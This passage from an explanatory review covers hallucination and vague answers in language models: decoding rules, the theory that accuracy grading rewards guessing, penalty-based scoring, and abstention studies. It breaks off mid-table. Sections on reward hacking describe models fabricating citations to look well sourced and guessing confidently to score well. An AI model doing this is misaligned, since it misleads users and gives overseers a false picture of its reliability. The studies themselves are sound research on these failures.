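# Hallucination and vague answers in language model reasoning: causes, decoding-time remedies and how to measure them

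## What are hallucination and vagueness, and how does a language model pick its words?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes how likely each *token* (a word or a piece of a word) is to come next, adds one token to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Most of the output is fluent and much of it is true, but some statements are false and read like the rest. Researchers call these hallucinations. They appear in one-line answers and in the long written reasoning that many recent models produce before they answer.

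An answer can also fail by leaving out what the user asked for, even if every sentence in it is true. Answers are therefore measured on both *factual precision*, the share of checkable claims in a text that are true, and *informativeness*, how much of what the user asked for the text supplies. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) treats the two as a trade-off and proposes a way for users to set the balance themselves.

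### Hallucination

The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception with no external stimulus. It is used loosely for language models. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on how users perceive the reliability of these systems, cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. It also cites a philosophical objection that a model doesn't misperceive anything, since truth plays no part in what it does.

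By most definitions, a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the source the user told the model to rely on. A false statement is a *factuality* error, and an unsupported one is a *faithfulness* error. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a factuality error with an answer that credits Thomas Edison with the telephone. Its example of a faithfulness error is a summary that puts the source of the Nile in the mountains of central Africa, when the supplied passage puts it in the Great Lakes region.

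The two checks can give different results. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives an example in which a model is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This answer is true of the real world but contradicts the passage, so whether it is a hallucination depends on which standard the user had in mind.

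Claims that nobody can verify are harder to classify. Older work on summarisation and translation called them *extrinsic* hallucinations, and used *intrinsic* hallucination for claims that contradict the source. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, gives a sensible rule for judging unverified claims. When the task requires an answer grounded in a supplied document, a claim the document doesn't support is already a failure, but when the question is open, failing to find a source leaves the claim unknown rather than false.

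Definitions of hallucination also differ on whether confidence matters. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), the loosest count any fluent error, while the strictest count only claims that a model states with unwarranted certainty. Under the strictest definitions, a wrong answer such as "I think it was Edison, but I'm not sure" may not be a hallucination.

### Vagueness

The literature has no settled definition of "vague generation". Researchers write about specificity, granularity, hedging or evasion, and often group them together. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a system for classifying politicians' interview answers, uses a single class for replies that are "indirect, vague, partial, or hedged". For language models, it helps to distinguish three forms of vagueness, because the model avoids error differently in each.

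Generic wording fits almost any question. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked several sizes of the model GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered, "You smash a mirror." Chatbot replies can be generic in the same way. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) labels replies separately for sensibleness and specificity, because a reply can make perfect sense and still suit any conversation.

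A coarser claim still carries information, but less of it. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) presents a dataset in which each question has several correct answers, ordered from fine to coarse. The actress Fiona Lewis's birthplace, for example, can be given as Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England. "Earth" is also true, but the paper counts it as trivial because anyone could give that answer without seeing her name in the question. Hiding the name is a useful way to test whether a coarse answer has become generic.

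Hedging weakens the commitment to a claim without changing the claim itself. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines this through *decisiveness*, which is how firmly a response makes each assertion, so one answer can contain both a firm claim and a hedged one. A hedge can also leave unclear which part of a claim is in doubt. Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that "probably March 10, 1879" could express doubt about the day, the month or the year.

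In December 2023, for example, Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times, "When was Mark Bils born?" They got March 22, May 19 and August 15, each time with the year 1958. Bils, an economist, was born on December 1, 1958.

| Answer | Kind |
|---|---|
| December 1, 1958 | Correct and specific |
| March 22, 1958 | Hallucination: specific and false |
| 1958 | Vague: a coarser true claim |
| Probably March 22, 1958 | Vague: a hedge around a false date |
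| Some time in the past | Vague: generic wording |
| I don't know | Abstention |

The model's samples agreed only on the year, so "1958" was the best answer it could support. It produced full dates anyway, partly because common training and testing practices reward guessing. Vagueness is sometimes a fault, but it can also be what a careful person would offer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) criticises earlier work for missing this and simply instructing annotators to prefer the more specific response.

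Ellinger and Groh measure the precision of a date by how far it narrows the range of possible dates. On their logarithmic scale, a thousand-year span scores 0 and the exact day scores 1. An answer that gives only the year, such as "1958", scores $\ln 1000 / \ln 365{,}000$, or about 0.54.

Dates are easy to compare for granularity because each day falls within a year, but even people disagree about free text. When Ellinger and Groh had two annotators compare the granularity of 200 pairs of answers, the two agreed on 68% of them. *Granuscore* (2026), an automatic measure of how fine-grained a text is, matched the final human labels less well than a word count did, though the two measures combined did better than either alone. Any single "vagueness score" should therefore be treated with some caution.

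### From scores to words

A language model's direct output is a list of numbers, one for every token in its vocabulary. These raw scores are *logits*. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities: raise $e$ to the power of each logit, then divide by the total so that everything sums to 1. Most systems also divide the logits by a *temperature* $T$ first, which gives token $i$ with logit $u_i$ the probability

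$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}.$$

Suppose the text so far is "Mark Bils was born on", and the model can choose only "March", "May" or "August" as the next token, with invented logits of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum of 11.11 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, the logits double to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

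*Entropy*, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how spread out such a distribution is. Here it falls from 1.20 bits at temperature 1 to 0.64 bits at temperature 0.5. Many methods treat high entropy as a sign that the model is uncertain.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each one computed from the question and all the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

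*Decoding* is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. The simplest rule, *greedy decoding*, takes the most probable token at every step. It is fast and repeatable, but it can miss the most probable sequence. If the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, greedy decoding takes A. If the best continuation after A has probability 0.5 and the best after B has 0.9, the greedy answer has a total probability of 0.30, while the path through B has 0.36. *Beam search* reduces this problem by keeping several partial answers, called beams. At each step it extends every beam with every possible token and keeps the few results with the highest total probability. In this example, two beams are enough to find the path through B.

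A wider search for probable text can produce worse text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, ran GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 32 beams, and it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more, it tended to stop at once and write nothing. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, describe a similar result from machine translation, where an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty one. One explanation they give is that the most probable output can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, even though that would be a very unusual result.

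The alternative is to draw the next token at random according to its probability. Plain sampling has the opposite weakness. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of poor candidates, and although each is improbable, together they come up often enough to derail a text. Two common rules cut off this tail. *Top-k sampling* keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. *Nucleus sampling*, or *top-p*, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ whose probabilities add up to at least $p$:

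$$\sum_{i \in V^{(p)}} p_i \ge p.$$

Both rules then rescale the survivors to sum to 1 and sample from them. In the birth-date example they work out as follows.

| Rule | March | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Plain sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2, temperature 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
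| Top-k, k = 2, temperature 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8, temperature 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8, temperature 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k keeps two candidates however lopsided the distribution is, while top-p keeps only "March" once its probability alone passes the threshold. Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p to adapt in this way because a small $k$ risks bland text where many continuations are reasonable, and a large $k$ admits bad tokens where only one or two are reasonable.

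### Chains of thought, and what training changes

A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to do this by putting a few worked examples before the question. They called the written reasoning a *chain of thought*. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when asked directly, but with a worked example to imitate, it wrote out the two steps and reached 9.

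Developers train a *reasoning model* to produce long chains of this kind without worked examples. The model generates the chain token by token, like any other text, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. Some providers show users the whole chain, some show a summary, and some show nothing. Yu and colleagues stress that even a full chain does not necessarily record how the model arrived at its answer.

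A reasoning step can go wrong in two ways. One example question from Wei and colleagues is whether a pear would sink in water. In a sound chain, the pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water's, so the pear floats. If the model writes 1.2 instead, its logic still holds but its conclusion is false. This error is an *unsupported premise*. If the model correctly writes 0.6 but concludes that the pear sinks, the error is an *invalid inference*. Both chains end in the same wrong answer, but looking up the density fixes only the first.

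The distinction is reasonably clear in practice. Yu and colleagues had two people label 48 chains independently. Their agreement was 0.65 for unsupported premises and 0.73 for invalid inferences, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Developers can try to prevent hallucination or vagueness during training or when the model generates text. Training changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers it uses to compute logits. *Pretraining* on large amounts of text produces a *base model*. Further training on example instructions and responses, often followed by optimisation for human preferences, produces an *instruction-tuned model*. A *decoding-time method* changes how the system generates or selects text without changing the parameters.

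Researchers define that second category more or less broadly. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) excludes prompt-writing. Welleck and colleagues survey both rules that act on single tokens and *meta-generation*, in which a program calls a model repeatedly and then votes, searches or revises. The broader definition is more useful for comparing remedies for hallucination, because voting and self-revision are alternatives to sampling rules. Token-level rules need the model's probabilities, which commercial services increasingly withhold, while many meta-generation methods need only the finished text.

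### The common tests

Five question sets recur in this research, two for reasoning and three mainly for facts. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which contains 8,500 grade-school problems that take several steps of arithmetic. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021) introduced StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions like the one in its title. To answer that one, the model has to work out that it should compare Aristotle's lifetime with when the laptop was invented.

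*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 question-and-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, along with documents that contain evidence for the answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) consider it now too easy to separate strong models, and in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* they introduce SimpleQA as a harder replacement. SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, and a grader marks every reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. If it asked for Bils's exact date of birth, "1958" would count as not attempted, the same grade as "I don't know", and "probably March 22, 1958" would count as incorrect despite the hedge. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and wrong labels.

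TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Lin and colleagues score each answer separately for truthfulness and informativeness. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. In their 2021 experiments, the most truthful model gave truthful answers 58% of the time, but answers that were both truthful and informative only 21% of the time.

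## Why do models invent specifics, and why do they sometimes answer vaguely instead?

The three birthdays ChatGPT gave for Mark Bils were all false, but each was a possible date, correctly spelled. Models make this kind of mistake far more often than they misspell a month. The best-known explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), revised for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that pretraining leads a model to produce false specifics even if its training text contains no errors. Developers then have little reason to train the guessing away, they argue, because most tests give a model that guesses a higher score than one that admits doubt.

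Their opening example is another birthday. They asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave dates in July, June and January, all wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn.

### Judging a statement and generating one

The first part of the argument compares two tasks. Each plausible text that a model might produce belongs either to the set of valid texts, $V$, or to the set of errors, $E$. The first task is to generate a valid text. The second, which looks easier, is to say whether a given text is valid. In this *Is-It-Valid* problem, half the examples come from the training text, which is assumed to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random.

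Any language model can serve as a judge of validity, because it assigns a probability to every text. Count a text as valid if its probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that judges badly in this way must also generate errors:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

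Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the model misjudges. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof treats the two possible misjudgements separately. If the model accepts an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$ and will sometimes generate it. The same error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the judging test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the judging error rate.

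If the model rejects valid texts, it has given each of them a probability of $1/|E|$ or less. A calibrated model gives texts at or below this threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, which is very little when errors far outnumber valid texts, so the rest goes to errors.

Birthdays show how strong the bound can be. Suppose that a model has never seen the birthdays that users ask about, and that people in its training text always answer such questions with a date. The best it can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects everything and misjudges the valid half of the test. With $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, the bound is $1 - 2/364$, or about 99.5%.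 (The 2 counts the valid replies, which are the correct date and "I don't know".) The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. This doesn't violate the bound, because the model puts all its probability on a reply that people in the training text never give, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

Pretraining discourages this escape. It minimises *cross-entropy*, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training text, where $\hat p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to text $x$. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1. They show that cross-entropy changes at a rate of exactly $\delta$ as $s$ moves away from 1. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small adjustment would lower cross-entropy, so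 training has not finished. OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear once

How well a model can judge validity depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows rules, so a model can recognise misspellings that it has never met. Birthdays follow no rule, and a model has to see each one. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the *singleton rate*, written sr: the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

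$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The third term matters only for small collections. It takes about 12 percentage points off the bound for a million examples and about 1.5 points for a hundred million.

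The share of facts seen only once in training estimates how often the next question will concern a fact that was absent from training. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist's catch contains many species that turned up only once, many more species are probably still uncaught, whereas if every species turned up ten times, few are missing.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a calibrated model that memorises every fact it saw, including singletons, and guesses only about the others. Its error rate is still very close to the singleton rate, so the bound does not mean that models get once-seen facts wrong. A real model can also fail to recall a fact it saw, but that is a different problem from missing knowledge.

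Nearly all mentions of country capitals are repeats, so the bound is close to zero for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Academic references fit the theory less well. Authors and publishers mention each work many times, so references should have a low singleton rate, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest a different cause, that the model represents the information poorly; a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

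Counting letters is a clear example of a poor representation causing errors. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it reads the word as a few tokens, such as "D" and "EEP", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out first and gets the right answer.

### What the theorem does not show

Several of the theorem's assumptions are unrealistic. Real training text contains falsehoods, states each fact in many ways, and doesn't consist of questions and answers drawn from the same distribution as users' questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors in all these cases, which would strengthen the result.

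Other simplifications limit what the theorem can explain. It counts a biography with one false sentence as an error, just like one with twenty. In the version for arbitrary facts, the only valid replies are the exact answer and "I don't know", which leaves out partial answers such as "some time in autumn". The theorem therefore explains why a model gives a wrong date, but not how it might choose between a date and a season.

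The bound's largest restriction is that it applies only to calibrated models, which in practice means base models. "Calibrated" here means only that the model's probabilities match the training text. A chatbot can depart from that text by saying "I don't know" more often than people do and still state its confidence accurately. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers from a fixed database of questions and answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Hallucination is therefore avoidable in principle, so its persistence in finished products needs a separate explanation.

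### Why accuracy grading favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Under accuracy grading, a correct answer gets 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Even a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

In a review of ten influential benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

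A blog post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers, so an accuracy score can hide a large difference in how often models are wrong. This comparison can't show what made one model more cautious, because the two differ in many other ways.

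In a more informative test added in the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA twice, once as usual and once with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. Without the note, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and answered 16.0% correctly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly. With the note, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% and answered 21.8% correctly, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

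When GPT-5-mini guessed more often, its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra attempts succeeded. It had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly.

### Charging for errors

A test can discourage guessing by taking points away for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule with a confidence threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

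$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in *Nature*.)

Suppose a model is 60% sure that Bils was born in 1958 and 90% sure that he was born in the 1950s, and the grader accepts a decade as an answer.

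| Answer | Expected score, accuracy grading | Expected score, $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 |
| The 1950s | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 |

If the grader accepts only the year, as in SimpleQA, answering with the decade scores zero under either rule. The model should then abstain if errors carry the penalty and guess 1958 if they don't.

If a decade earned full credit, a model that is 80% sure of the year would also score higher by answering "the 1950s", even though that is less useful, because giving the year has an expected score of only 0.2. Half credit for the decade would solve both cases in this example. The decade would then have an expected score of 0.15, which is worse than giving the year at 80% confidence but better than abstaining at 60%. In general, a fair discount depends on how much information the coarser answer loses.

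### The open-rubric experiment

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add an *open rubric*, which states the penalty in the question itself. They propose this because some errors do more harm than others. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous. If the penalty isn't stated, the model lacks information about how cautious its answer should be.

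A February 2026 experiment tested whether an open rubric changes which methods look worth adopting. Four models answered the full SimpleQA set with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if they don't, it says "I don't know". Each cell below shows the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

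| Model | Rubric hidden, no penalty | Rubric hidden, penalty 1 | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

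When the rubric is hidden and there is no penalty, the score is plain accuracy, and the safeguard lowers it for every model. The share of wrong answers is the first column minus the second. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut that share from 44% to 14% but lowered accuracy by seven points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, even though it removed two thirds of the model's errors.

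When the questions include the rubric, the safeguard improves every score, including the one without a penalty. But a model told never to abstain can't use the safeguard as designed, so the experimenters replaced it with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. The small gains in the third column therefore come from choosing between answers, not from abstaining.

Even without the safeguard, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" to every question.

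Other experiments found that models adjusted even less. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models with announced penalties for wrong answers, on questions ranging from grade-school arithmetic to expert-level science. The models still answered almost every question, even when the penalty was so high that the best policy was to abstain often. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* took multiple-choice medical questions, removed the correct option and added "I abstain" as a choice. Models rarely chose to abstain, even when the researchers hid the question.

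An open rubric can thus make caution worth rewarding, but current models don't reliably follow one. The *Nature* experiment didn't train any models on open-rubric questions, so the idea that such training would make them less error-prone remains a prediction. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that hidden rubrics are closer to ordinary use, because people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers.

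### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination results from the design of the *transformer*, the neural network behind current language models, and not from incentives. A transformer always computes a next token, so in their view it has no way to withhold an answer. They also claim that it stores associations between words rather than facts about the world, and that a low token probability shows only that similar text was rare in training, so the model can't use it to detect gaps in its knowledge.

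"I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and a model can learn when to produce it. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept this but regard the phrase as one more learned pattern with no knowledge behind it. The pattern is still useful if it appears on the right questions, as GPT-5-mini's abstentions mostly did. Kalai and colleagues also cite experiments in which a model's internal activity, or its replies when asked about its confidence, helped predict whether its answers were correct. These results are evidence against the claim that a model has no usable sign of its own uncertainty.

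As evidence for their view, Ackermann and Emanuilov describe a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain if the claim fails. In their tests it stopped every false answer. But a checker that already has the relevant facts should do this, like the database in Kalai and colleagues' example. The result supports using outside knowledge but doesn't show that better incentives would fail.

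A more serious objection is that proving a guess maximises a score doesn't prove that the score taught models to guess. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed indirect link is that developers choose their data, training methods and final models partly by benchmark results, and so favour models that guess. This is plausible, but the SimpleQA comparisons don't test it. Three of the four researchers behind the theory have also worked for OpenAI, and blaming the whole field's tests is convenient for a developer.

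*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closer to a test. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal is a well-sourced answer, and the stand-in is an answer that looks well sourced. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open-weight models at different stages of training. The share of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training (the stages that follow pretraining) and 56.7% after it.

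Naboulsi then held each model fixed and changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result. He also trained a simple preference model on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether they were real. It preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output cited more sources.

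All this fits the incentive account, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation. Post-trained models follow instructions, and a model that tries to supply citations on request will supply some false ones. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most in the cases that most invited it, but it didn't. His verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because a proper test would have to change the reward during training.

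*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) does change the reward, but in the opposite direction, by adding credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Training rewards can therefore change how often a model guesses. This makes the proposed remedy more credible, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from the tests now in use.

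### Why models sometimes answer vaguely

Early neural chatbots often gave vague replies instead of inventing specifics. In 2015, Jiwei Li and colleagues found that conversation models of the time answered all sorts of remarks with replies such as "I don't know". A generic reply suits many situations, so it is common in the training text and gets a high probability, while the probability of a specific reply is divided among many alternatives. A system that looks for the single most probable reply therefore tends to choose the generic one, even when most people would have said something specific. Li and colleagues addressed this by penalising replies that would be probable whatever the user had said.

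With the unseen birthday, the same probabilities can lead a model either to invent a date or to answer vaguely. Suppose 1% of the replies to such questions in the training text are "I don't know". A calibrated model gives that reply a probability of 1% and each of the 365 dates about 0.27%.

- Sampling produces a date 99% of the time, and the date is almost always wrong.
- An exhaustive search for the most probable reply finds "I don't know", because no single date comes close to 1%.
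- Greedy decoding produces a date again. If dates begin with the month, each month has a probability of around 8% as the first token, while "I" has only 1%.

The model's knowledge is the same in all three cases, and only the decoding rule differs.

Holtzman and colleagues later found a related pattern behind beam search's repetitive text. People regularly use words that a model gives a low probability, while beam search avoids them. These findings explain blandness in older systems better than in current assistants, which have had much more training after pretraining and usually sample their replies.

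Further training can itself encourage vagueness. If "I don't know" earns 0.9 of the credit for a correct answer, a model that is 85% sure should decline. A developer who sets this reward too high will get a model that withholds answers it probably knows. Preference training may have a subtler effect. It uses a *preference model* to score replies in place of human judges, and any bias in the scores can pass into the chatbot. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines vagueness as one such bias. For its tests, a language model rewrites replies to touch on many aspects of a topic but give little detail about any of them. The rewritten replies sound comprehensive, and a judge who doesn't need the details might not notice that they are missing.

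A model can also be vague for a good reason. Anyone born in 1958 was born in the 1950s, so the decade is at least as likely to be right as the year. In general, a claim is at least as likely to be true as any claim that implies it. When errors would do serious harm, an uncertain model can reduce the risk by giving a broader answer, and this is often what its users would want. Some decoding-time methods are designed to do this. But a model may also give a broader answer when it could have given the exact one, and the reader sees the same words in both cases.

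### When a model answers "Unknown"

Abstentions are ambiguous in a similar way. "Unknown" may be the right reply to a question that has no answer, or the model may have failed to solve a question that has one. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, separate these cases with a framework called WakenLLM. They gave models reasoning problems correctly labelled true, false or unknown, and looked for cases where the model said "Unknown" although the problem had a definite answer, and cases where the problem was undecidable but the model couldn't work out why.

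They then gave the models cues to reconsider, in two stages. For GPT-4o, the second stage corrected 44% of the remaining mistakes on FOLIO and 28% on FLD, two sets of formal logic problems, but only about 8% on story-like questions about science and the arts. Repeating the first prompt on items where it had not changed the result hardly helped, as more than 95% of those results stayed the same.

Misread facts and missing steps of reasoning together generally made up 80% or more of GPT-4o's mistakes. Excessive caution, in which the model had enough evidence and still said "Unknown", was almost absent from the logic problems. It accounted for 2.4% of the mistakes on the science questions and 5.4% on the arts questions.

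Pressing a model to reconsider could also make it stop giving a definite answer. On the science questions, about 27% of GPT-4o's earlier wrong answers changed to "Unknown", compared with 3% for the older GPT-3.5, which more often stuck to a definite but false answer. A benchmark that counts only false answers would record GPT-4o's change as an improvement, even though the model answered no more questions correctly.

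In a January 2026 revision of the paper, Ling and colleagues attributed more of the problem to the prompt. When they added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false questions, accuracy dropped sharply. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated random word had a similar effect, which suggests that the models weren't just expressing doubt. The drop alone is weak evidence, since a third option would lower accuracy from a half to a third even with random guessing. Stronger evidence is that the correct answer often still appeared in the models' written reasoning and in the activity of their middle layers, and only the final output changed. The effect emerged with instruction tuning, grew with problem difficulty and was weaker in larger models.

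## Does step-by-step reasoning make false statements more or less common?

Developers of reasoning models have reported both increases and decreases in false statements. DeepSeek found that R1 scored higher on SimpleQA after reasoning training, while OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain the discrepancy.

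Adding reasoning to a model can mean two things. A developer can train an ordinary model into a reasoning model, or a user can switch reasoning on in a finished model without changing its parameters. Switching it on usually produces more correct answers to short factual questions. Training has mixed effects, and two prominent early reasoning models had a higher proportion of false claims in their long answers than their ordinary counterparts did.

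### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yao and colleagues tested twelve pairs of models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, without documents or web search. Each pair consists of a reasoning model and the ordinary model it started from, or a close relative. The developers had used three training recipes:

- *Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.* The model first learns from examples of long reasoning. It then attempts problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and earns a reward when its final answer is correct.
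- *Reinforcement learning only.* The model skips the examples.
- *Fine-tuning only.* The model learns from examples, usually written by a stronger reasoning model. Researchers call this *distillation*.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each reasoning model gained or lost against its counterpart.

| Recipe | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | +4.7 | +2.2 |
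| | Qwen3-32B | +0.9 | +4.0 |
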